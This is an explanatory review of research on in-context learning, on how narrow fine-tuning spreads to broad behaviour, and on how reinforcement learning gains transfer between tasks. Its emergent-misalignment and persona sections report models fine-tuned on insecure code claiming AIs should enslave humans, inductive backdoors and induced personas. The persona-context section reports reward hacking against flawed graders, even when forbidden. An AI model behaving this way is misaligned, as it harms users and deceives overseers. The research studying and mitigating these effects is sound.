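Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) showed in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that the outcome depends on task diversity, the number of distinct tasks in the training data. Their tasks had eight inputs instead of one, and each prompt held up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it moved towards the general predictor.

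The team found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more examples of the same tasks brought the network closer to the memorising predictor. Above it, more examples brought the network closer to the general predictor, even though the memorising one would have had a lower training loss. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and increasing the network's size raised it.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat the network's output as a mixture:

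output = p × memorising prediction + (1 − p) × general prediction

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The first term of η measures fit, where N is the amount of training and ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. The second term penalises complexity. K_M and K_G are the Kolmogorov complexities of the memorising and general predictors, which the team estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. K_M grows with the number of tasks because the memorising predictor has to store them all. The team fitted α, β and γ to the behaviour of trained networks.

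Suppose α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.1 and the complexity penalty is 20. After 10,000 training steps, η is 10 − 20 = −10, and the network is almost purely general. After 40,000 steps, η is zero and the predictors have equal shares. After 90,000 steps, η is 10 and memorising dominates. If extra tasks double the penalty to 40, the changeover moves from 40,000 to 160,000 steps. A network with many training tasks may therefore look permanently general only because training stopped before the changeover.

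In linear regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. It also worked well for sequences of coloured balls and for classification. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more, which is consistent with the higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found for larger networks. However, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorising even at high task diversity, where Raventós and colleagues had reported movement only towards the general predictor.

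The formula describes settings with just two plausible solutions, and the team tested it only on sequences from the training tasks. A short program may also be hard for a transformer to implement, so compressed size is a rough measure of complexity.

### General solutions that appear first and fade

This order is the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorises first and generalises later. The network also stores whole tasks here, rather than the individual examples it stores in grokking. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, therefore find "memorising" misleading and call the later solution specialised. It still predicts new examples of the training tasks, so it generalises within the training distribution.

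They derived the order from the data alone, using artificial documents on a fixed set of topics, each with its own word frequencies. The general predictor for a new topic uses a simple rule:

probability of a word = (times it has appeared + 1) / (words so far + size of vocabulary)

With a vocabulary of four words, a word that appears four times in the first six words has a probability of 5/10. The amount of data needed to learn this rule doesn't depend on the number of topics. The specialised predictor has to learn every topic's word frequencies, so it needs more training tokens than there are frequencies. For 512 topics and 32 words, that is more than about 16,000 tokens. Ten times as many topics require ten times as many tokens. One-layer transformers closely matched both predictions. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network given ever more data will eventually lose the general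 solution unless its size or training budget is limited.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence of such a size limit and identified a separate circuit for each solution. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols produced by a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the current symbol determines the odds for the next one.

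The general circuit is an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came after them. The memorising circuit, a "task recognition head", combines information about every neighbouring pair of symbols into a task vector, which identifies the chain. A later layer uses this vector and the current symbol to retrieve the odds it has stored. When the researchers inserted the task vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the network made predictions for the first chain.

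With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks never formed the induction head. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, they generalised for a while and then memorised. Above 7,000, the general solution seems to last, although this figure is an extrapolation. The lower threshold depends on how quickly the induction head forms relative to the memorising circuit. It doubled when the researchers made the induction head slower to learn, and rose tenfold when they gave the memorising circuit each chain's identity. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store.

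Networks may not need distinct circuits to go through this sequence, however. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) reproduced it with kernel regression, which uses fixed features and can't build circuits. The regression first learned the average training task, then approximately the general solution, and finally finer details that pulled its answers towards the nearest training task. On this account, the general solution is an underfitted version of the memorising one. Turnbull and Simon also substantially delayed memorisation in transformers by removing some of these finer details from the set of training tasks, without changing the number of tasks. Task diversity therefore depends on how the tasks are distributed as well as how many there are.

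### Beyond the training tasks

The new tasks in these experiments came from the same family as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* describes a harder test that left part of the family out of training. Each task was a linear function with ten inputs, which can be pictured as a direction in ten-dimensional space. The training tasks all lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction.

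When that angle was below about 120°, the transformers did well only on tasks inside the training region. Above 120°, they did about equally well in every direction, including nearly the opposite one. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135°. The best possible predictor for the training region could not do equally well in every direction, because it would use the closest direction within the region. Networks trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the region, and those trained on many similar tasks succeeded only inside it.

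This is less extrapolation than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, about 94% of directions lie within 120° of a fixed one, and more than 99% lie within 135°. But a region of 45° covers less than 1%, and networks trained on that region already did better on distant tasks than the region's best predictor. All the tasks, however, were linear functions. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, cite this study and two others as evidence that in-context learning extrapolates to new tasks only to a limited extent.

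A prompt may also describe a familiar task in an unfamiliar way, such as a company's private name for a standard operation. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analyse instructions that training never paired with the intended task. For a prompt with n examples, their bound has the form

error ≤ βe^(−αn) + model error

where α reflects how clearly each example separates the intended task from its rivals. A misleading instruction raises β, but by an amount that doesn't grow with n, so enough examples can outweigh it. If α is 0.5, an instruction that makes β 20 times as large can be offset by six more examples. If every example comes with a different misleading instruction, the cost keeps growing and may cancel out the benefit of more examples. The "model error" term covers any difference between a real model and the idealised Bayesian predictor in the theory,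 and it need not be small.

The team tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, using three-digit additions written with the wrong symbol. When every example used × for addition, the probabilities of the correct digits stabilised as the number of examples grew. They still fluctuated with close to 50 examples when the symbol varied randomly between ×, / and −.

The choice of examples also matters. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both "capital" and "largest city", while "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rules out "capital". When naming the sport associated with a country, Qwen3-235B scored 60% after eight examples that pointed clearly to one rule, but only 20% after eight ambiguous ones.

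Under the same theory, a prompt can't select a wholly unfamiliar task, but a model may still manage the task as a series of familiar steps. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on six-digit addition and used seven-digit addition as the new task. A plan made up of practised operations gave fairly steady probabilities from step to step. A plan that required seven-digit additions did worse than answering directly. The researchers supplied both plans and gave the model extra training on the steps of the first plan, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can find a good plan on its own.

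### Selecting a known function or learning a new one

The memorising predictor selects a function it already knows, since the slope it uses is stored in its weights. The general predictor gets the slope of about 0.5 from the prompt and so learns a new function. That function is still a straight line, a type the predictor learned to fit in training.

Large models can do both. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that language models have separate attention heads for recognising the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and for learning which texts go with which answer. Learning to match texts with answers could still involve selection, though, since models learn what a positive review looks like during training.

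Random functions provide better evidence of learning, because they can't have been in the training data. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 noisy examples of each function, which had one to four inputs. They compared the models with Gaussian-process regression, which had the advantage of being set up for the kind of function used, and with a method that repeated the answer for the nearest earlier input.

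The models' errors were well below those of the copying method and generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression as the number of examples grew. The two larger models did better than the smallest, with no measurable difference between the two. The models were therefore fitting new functions, at least while the examples stayed in the prompt. This is good evidence that large models can learn new functions of a familiar kind, such as numerical curves, but not that a prompt can give a model a new method of learning.

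A model can also predict well without being able to state the rule. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, tested four models with 24 to 72 billion weights on artificial rules about attributes that could be low, medium or high. For example, an item might qualify if its second attribute is high and its fifth is not low. Each prompt had 100 or 200 labelled examples, and the researchers checked that these were enough to identify a single rule.

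The models often predicted new labels accurately but stated the wrong rule, typically adding irrelevant attributes or allowing too many levels. They may have been using an approximately correct rule, or using the correct one without being able to describe it. Fine-tuning them to both predict labels and state the rule greatly improved their descriptions, including for rules that combined attributes in ways the fine-tuning had not covered. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

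Realistic documents are harder to learn from than lists of examples. *CL-bench* (2026) has 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge from a long context, and in February 2026 the best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. Much stronger models have come out since, so the reasons for failure are more informative than the score. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues found that 12 methods for retrieving information and checking answers helped only a little. About 77% of the requirements for a correct answer, such as local rules and formats, did not appear in the user's question, but over 95% could be traced to the context. The models often failed to treat this information as rules that applied to their answers.

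## How training on narrow examples changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which a prompt does not, so training on examples of one task can alter the model's answers on any subject. Experiments since 2025 show that fine-tuning on narrow data can have effects far beyond the task, though developers usually expect the effects to stay within it.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

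In *emergent misalignment*, training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). Each answer was code that contained a security flaw, with no comment or warning. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

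The team then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The misaligned answers included illegal advice, praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AIs should enslave humans.

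Training on secure code did not have this effect, so coding practice alone can't explain it. Training a model to comply with harmful requests didn't have this effect either. The insecure-code model usually still refused such requests, but it gave harmful answers to innocent questions. In the most informative control, the team kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it explicitly, for example for teaching, and the model showed no similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content, because the same flawed code can help a user who asked for it and harm one who didn't.

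How closely the questions resembled the training data affected the results. When the team asked for answers in the form of Python code, misalignment rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured this resemblance for 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Before fine-tuning, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity on these prompts and on the training examples. In all twelve settings they tested, the more similar the activity, the more malicious the answers tended to be after fine-tuning.

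Emergent misalignment also depends on the model. Betley and colleagues found a rate of misaligned answers of about 50% in GPT-4.1 and almost no misalignment in weaker models. The effect also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained, so safety training is not needed to cause it. However, the usual scoring method may inflate the rates. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B appeared misaligned even after fine-tuning on benign data. Manual checks showed that the method wrongly counted some kinds of response as emergent misalignment.

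### Harmless examples with broad effects

Training on harmless examples can also change behaviour elsewhere. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asked for a bird species and the answer was a nineteenth-century name no longer in use. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were still the nineteenth century. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and put the number of US states at 38.

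Training on the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model answer as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. Training it to name only Israeli dishes led to partisan answers about Israeli politics. This fine-tuning strengthened internal features related to Israel in general, but not those related to Israeli food.

Some of these effects are more robust than others. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) notes that the bird names had a much weaker effect on one open-weight model than on GPT-4.1, and no significant effect on Qwen3-8B. Its own experiments found only a small effect from training on the old names alone. By contrast, a version of the city-name experiment in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) made Qwen3-14B volunteer German nationalist views. A broad effect in one model is therefore weak evidence that the same data will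 produce it in another.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used data closer to what a business might choose. They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The team fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and scored the political lean of its answers on other topics:

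shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

Training on right-leaning or left-leaning examples moved answers in the same political direction across most categories, including criminal justice and everyday matters such as holiday planning. Accuracy on school mathematics changed by at most one percentage point. The result held when other judges rated the answers, and it also held for Gemma 3, an open-weight model. Putting five of the training examples in a prompt moved the original model's answers in the same direction, but much less.

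The team also wrote 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views and 85 designed to draw out hard-left views, and scored how extreme the answers were from 0 to 1.

| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| After right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| After left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Both fine-tuned models became more extreme in both directions, so neither had simply shifted left or right. Graham and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism, but the models seem to adopt specific personas that depend on details of the data. The researchers also picked the categories by hand, so the models may have changed in ways that nobody looked for.

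### Why a persona can fit better than a narrow rule

A persona is a coherent character or stance that a language model can express. Pretraining text has many authors and characters, so a model learns to imitate many personas before fine-tuning begins. Betley, Cocola and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why training might strengthen one of these instead of teaching a rule about birds:

probability of an explanation after training ∝ its prior probability × the probability it gives to the training answers

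The speaker using the old bird names could be an ordinary modern assistant, a person from the nineteenth century, or a modern assistant with a special habit of using old names for birds. If the ordinary assistant would give an old name one time in ten and the other two always would, ten examples reduce the odds of the ordinary assistant, relative to either alternative, by a factor of 10 billion.

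The remaining two explanations predict every example equally well, so the examples can't change the odds between them. If the nineteenth-century speaker starts out 1,000 times more probable than the assistant with the special habit, it is still 1,000 times more probable after 208 examples. The choice therefore depends on inductive bias.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that the bias favours the broad persona because pretraining text includes many people from the nineteenth century but nobody who is from that century only when naming birds. They cite an experiment by Turner and colleagues (2025) on malicious medical advice, in which narrow misalignment needed larger weights to fit the training data as well as broad misalignment did. This resembles the preference for efficient circuits in grokking. But nobody had made the same measurement for the bird names, and the explanation came after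 the results, so it does not let a developer predict which persona a new data set will strengthen.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe more direct evidence that personas are involved. In work by Wang and colleagues (2025), training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature inside the model, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have raised or lowered misalignment by adding or subtracting such patterns of activity. A prompt can also bring out a persona without any fine-tuning. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as him, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53.

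Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested whether misalignment comes from a change of character or from generalising wrong content. Using questions about health, careers and car maintenance, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B either on incorrect advice or on answers written in a malicious character. Incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment but lowered scores on a general knowledge test. The malicious character produced much more misalignment and barely affected those scores.

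This shows that a model can change character without losing knowledge, but the comparison is biased towards the persona account because the malicious answers displayed harmful intent openly and the test counted only clear harmful intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Other teams have found substantial misalignment after training on bad advice, so the near absence of misalignment here may depend on the models or the strict scoring.

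If a model adopts a persona because nothing in the training data contradicts it, adding ordinary answers should weaken that persona. The evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the examples to cause emergent misalignment. But the ideological shift that Graham and colleagues studied persisted when they mixed in generic data, perhaps because generic answers have little political content and so are compatible with either persona.

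### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Developers can easily measure how often a fine-tuned model shows a behaviour in the domain it trained on. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that this rate often predicts the rate in another domain:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

The function Φ⁻¹, the probit, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. The constants α and β must be fitted for each pair of domains. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.8, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions has a predicted position of −0.5 on home repair questions, or a rate of 31%. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the predicted position rises to 0.3 and the predicted rate to 62%.

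The team fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively. In each of the 14 pairs of domains in their main analysis, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation in the converted rates. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median of 94% of the variation explained for flattery but 67% for unsafe advice. One model's unsafe behaviour also spread much less from sports to medicine than the others' did, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39–0.66.

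Miller and colleagues found the same kind of relation for the accuracy of image models. The relation doesn't predict the spread to an untested domain, because fitting the line requires measurements there. It does show why some obvious precautions are of limited use. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so less unsafe behaviour elsewhere came with weaker learning of the trained behaviour.

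For unsafe advice, updating only the last three layers gave a lower slope than updating the first three in all ten pairs of domains. From medicine to home repairs, for example, the slope was 0.37 instead of 0.63. Flattery spread almost equally whichever layers were updated. Mukherjee and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. Adding a pattern of unsafe activity directly to the network worked best in the middle layers, and the spread showed no consistent trend with depth.

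### When behaviour stays tied to its context

Fine-tuning data often include a fixed system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's question. Sometimes the learned behaviour appears only with that prompt, and sometimes it spreads to others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, influences a model's behaviour in every context, while more local personas influence it only in particular ones. The learned behaviour should therefore spread widely if the training context brings out a persona close to the default, and stay confined if that persona is more distant.

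They measured confinement as

narrowness = rate in the training context − average rate in other contexts

After being trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B did so in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under other prompts. The difference, about 17 percentage points, measures how narrow the learned behaviour was.

The team trained 120 models, one for each combination of four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two base models. Before each run, they averaged the base model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts with the training prompt, and measured how far this was from the average for the default context. When the two averages were further apart, the trained behaviour tended to be more confined to the training context, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The distance can be used to rank contexts by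 how confined the behaviour is likely to be, but it doesn't reliably predict how often the behaviour will appear elsewhere.

To test whether closeness to the default context causes the spread, the researchers first trained models to respond to web text in a chosen context as they would in the default one. The effects of later training in that context spread more widely in all nine cases. Under a "playful mentor" prompt, the narrowness of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the check that awards the reward) fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

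In a control experiment, training the model to match two unrelated personas left the distance almost unchanged, but the narrowness of flattery fell from 26 to 17 points. Some of the extra spread may therefore come from additional training of any kind. However, the same control increased narrowness for reward hacking, so additional training can't explain the whole effect.

The theory also suggests a way to confine a behaviour, which is to penalise changes in the default context during training:

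total loss = task loss in the training context + change in outputs in the default context

With this penalty, goblin mentions outside the training context fell from 39% to 4.5%, while those inside it rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues also used the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems with a flawed grader. Without it, the model exploited the flaw in 42–55% of answers, depending on the system prompt, including 54% when the prompt forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt, and most of the gain in accuracy remained. This result is useful but supports the theory less strongly, because the exploit also disappeared from the training context rather than staying there. The team suggests that the penalty kept the model from trying the exploit often enough for training to reinforce it.

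Training can also change which existing behaviour a model shows without changing the behaviours themselves. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, write such a model as a mixture of policies, where a policy is a way of responding to prompts:

probability of an answer = w₁ × (its probability under policy 1) + w₂ × (its probability under policy 2)

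Reinforcement learning can raise the average reward just by changing the two policies' shares of the mixture, w₁ and w₂. If each share is set by an adjustable score, the score for policy i changes at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where rᵢ is the policy's reward on the training tasks and r̄ is the mixture's average reward. The policy with the higher training reward therefore comes to dominate the mixture, regardless of how it behaves on other tasks.

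The team built a small version of this with Gemma 3 1B and school science questions labelled A or B. The model responded about equally often as "Alice", who answered only questions labelled A, and as "Bob", who answered only questions labelled B. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same apart from the label. The model could still answer the B questions, but it now almost always responded as Alice, who refused to. Training on the B questions had the opposite effect.

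The result was similar in models with up to 27 billion weights and when A and B were different sets of questions. Barzdukas and colleagues built the two policies deliberately and don't expect natural failures to look much like them. Their experiment shows that accuracy can fall without a loss of ability, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in playful metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

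The mentions of goblins and gremlins came from a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problems. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. For example, if the rate doubled from 4% to 8% with the prompt, it would also have roughly doubled without it, from 0.05% to 0.1%. The behaviour therefore spread to other contexts, though it remained much more common under the Nerdy prompt.

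OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop made the model mention goblins more often. Rewarded answers contained goblins, some of the model's answers became fine-tuning data, and training on them made goblins more likely again. OpenAI found many answers containing goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

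However, training on a model's answers does not usually strengthen a trait by itself. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs, starting with traits such as superstitious optimism. With ordinary fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded, and they grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials in the version that used free-form documents. They grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent outputs to those of the original. The models were mostly small, but the results suggest that fine-tuning data alone would be more likely to maintain the goblin mentions than to increase them, and that the increase depended on continued reward.

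OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins.

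## How far reinforcement learning gains transfer to other tasks

Personas and verbal habits can spread far beyond the examples a model trained on. Developers hope that skills will too, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works directly only on tasks whose answers a program can check. A program can check the answer to an equation, but not whether a legal argument is persuasive. If practice on equations doesn't improve a model's legal arguments, developers need another way to train it to write them.

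### How verifiable rewards change a model

The model makes several attempts at a task, and a grader scores each one. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used three typical graders. A mathematics answer scored 1 if it was equivalent to the reference answer, a program if it passed every test, and a general knowledge answer if its text matched the reference. Anything else scored 0. When the team checked 100 training examples by hand, the graders were right 94% of the time for mathematics, 99% for code and 97% for general knowledge.

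A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose two of eight attempts at an equation are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The model can therefore learn only from solutions it already produces occasionally, which also limits how it learns to combine skills. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, and report that several wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2–3% of the time.

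A reinforcement learning update strengthens everything that made a correct attempt more likely. This may include habits that help on other tasks, such as checking a result, and habits that help only on the training tasks.

### Eighteen open models and three controlled runs

Hu and colleagues compared 18 open-weight models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models. They used 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

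Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domain they were trained in, and 12 got worse elsewhere. Without the two largest gains, the average change in the training domain would be slightly negative. One of those two models went from 0.5% to 76.8% on a set of simple programming problems, probably because it learned to give answers in the required form. The paper gives two different figures, −23 and −39 points, for this model's change outside programming.

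The second part of the study is better evidence, because it held the base model and training method fixed. The team took a model with 1.5 billion weights that could already reason at length and trained three copies of it on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on general knowledge. None of them improved significantly overall outside its own domain. The mathematics model improved at code, but both it and the code model got worse at knowledge tasks. The knowledge model improved at mathematics but got worse in its own domain, although its training reward rose by 71%.

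Much of the decline on knowledge tasks came from one financial benchmark, where scores fell from 52% to between 41% and 47%. Scores on legal questions and on checking facts against tables changed by at most one point.

Hu and colleagues conclude that gains transfer between tasks that need similar reasoning. They labelled the steps in worked solutions and found that mathematics and code had the most similar mix of steps, while code and knowledge tasks had the least similar. But this similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain why training on knowledge tasks helped mathematics but not the reverse. When they repeated the mathematics training with another algorithm and then with another base model, the gain in mathematics again exceeded the change elsewhere by about 5 points. However, the other base model improved slightly outside mathematics, so the gap is a more robust finding than the decline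 in other tasks.

### Transfer between environments

An agent's environment consists of what it observes, the actions it can take and their effects. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with 7 billion weights in one of five text-based environments and tested it in all five. A transfer matrix sets out results of this kind, with a row for each training environment and a column for each test environment. This is part of theirs, with changes in percentage points:

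| Trained on | Online shopping | Search questions | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Score before training* | *28.6%* | *31.2%* | *67.0%* |
| Online shopping | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +12.2 |
| Search questions | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +13.3 |
| Grid world | −18.3 | −1.8 | **+21.8** |

The bold diagonal shows the gain in the training environment, and the other entries show the transfer to other environments. Transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Practice on search questions raised shopping success by 18.5 points, from 28.6% to 47.1%, but shopping practice raised success on search questions by only 2.1 points. A negative entry means that training reduced success, as when practice in the grid world lowered shopping success to 10.3%.

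Xi and colleagues explain some of these entries by the agents' behaviour. The agent trained on search learned to look up key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box, an approach that also works in the shopping task. The agent trained in the grid world came to depend on the list of available actions that it was given at every step.

Training in one of the five environments raised success in that environment by an average of 41 points, but in the others by only 3.4. Within an environment, gains carried over well to harder tasks. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised success on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

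*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that transfer was usually negative. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in one of four environments, from two different starting points, and success in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 cases. Both starting models had already been trained in at least one of the test environments, so their success rates had more room to fall than those of Xi and colleagues' models, which may explain why the two studies' results differ.

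Training an agent on a box-pushing puzzle damaged its performance on other tasks less than training it in a simulated household, even though the household was more realistic. Adding irrelevant details to what the agent read, such as the colour of a wall, usually reduced the damage but often didn't remove it. After household training, for example, the success rate on a shopping task was 23.8% with the extra details and 15.2% without them, compared with 34.4% before training.

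### Broad and narrow training

Training in several environments gives better results overall. Xi and colleagues trained an agent on shopping and then on a crafting game. It kept nearly all its shopping skill and scored 82.5% on the game, slightly more than an agent trained only on the game. Agents trained in all five environments, either one after another or mixed together, did well in all of them. But these tests mostly measure how well an agent can hold several trained skills at once. Results in unseen environments were mixed. An agent trained on the crafting game scored 38.3% on shopping, but that fell to 23.0% after further training in the grid world.

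Studies with many more environments give better evidence that variety helps. In *Agent-World* (2026), raising the number of training environments from zero to about 2,000 increased the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%, though returns diminished after about 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, with between 50 and 85 environments. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), agents that had learned to search a fictional world for answers did about as well in new worlds that shared no facts with it. These tests all involve the same broad kind of work as the training, so they don't show that variety helps with distant tasks.

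Evidence for transfer across subjects is weaker. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 20,000 artificial programming problems of four kinds with training on 25,000 real contest problems. The artificial set led to better results in mathematics, but the two sets differed in source as well as variety, so the gain can't be attributed to variety alone. Hu and colleagues also trained a model on equal parts of mathematics, code and general knowledge. It improved at code but lost 3.6 points in mathematics, so training on a mixture doesn't guarantee gains even in the subjects it contains.

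Training on a narrow set of tasks can make a model worse at others. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one of six categories of visual puzzle at a time. Training on geometry lowered scores in three of the other five categories and produced the smallest total gains elsewhere. They suggest that many of the geometry tasks require only estimating a single quantity, which the model can learn to read off the picture. This explanation is plausible, but one narrow category is not much evidence for it.

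Training on mathematics transfers well to some subjects but not all. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model improved at logic problems and puzzles mainly when it practised those tasks, but its mathematics score rose by about 20 points whichever subject it practised. One founder of a company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities.

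### Between checkable and open-ended tasks

A reward model, a separate network trained on people's preferences, can score answers that a program can't check. It rates a whole response without seeing a reference answer. Developers usually apply reward models and program checks to different prompts, which makes the two kinds of reward hard to compare. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the reward separately. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, and used 5,000 prompts or examples.

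| Training | Mathematics | Code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics prompts, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics solutions | 65.8% | 62.2% | 5.2% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations | 46.2% | 64.6% | 2.6% |

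The conversation score is how often another AI model preferred the tested model's answers over a reference model's, after adjustment. With a different judge, the scores were much lower but their order was the same.

Reinforcement learning on chat prompts improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. Conversation improved much less when the model trained on mathematics than when it trained on chat. Most of the gain in mathematics from chat training came early. With 1,000 chat prompts, the model already scored 76.4% in mathematics, while its conversation score was 34.8% and still rising steeply. Better formatting explains little of the gain in mathematics, because formatting mistakes accounted for only 1.8 points of the original errors.

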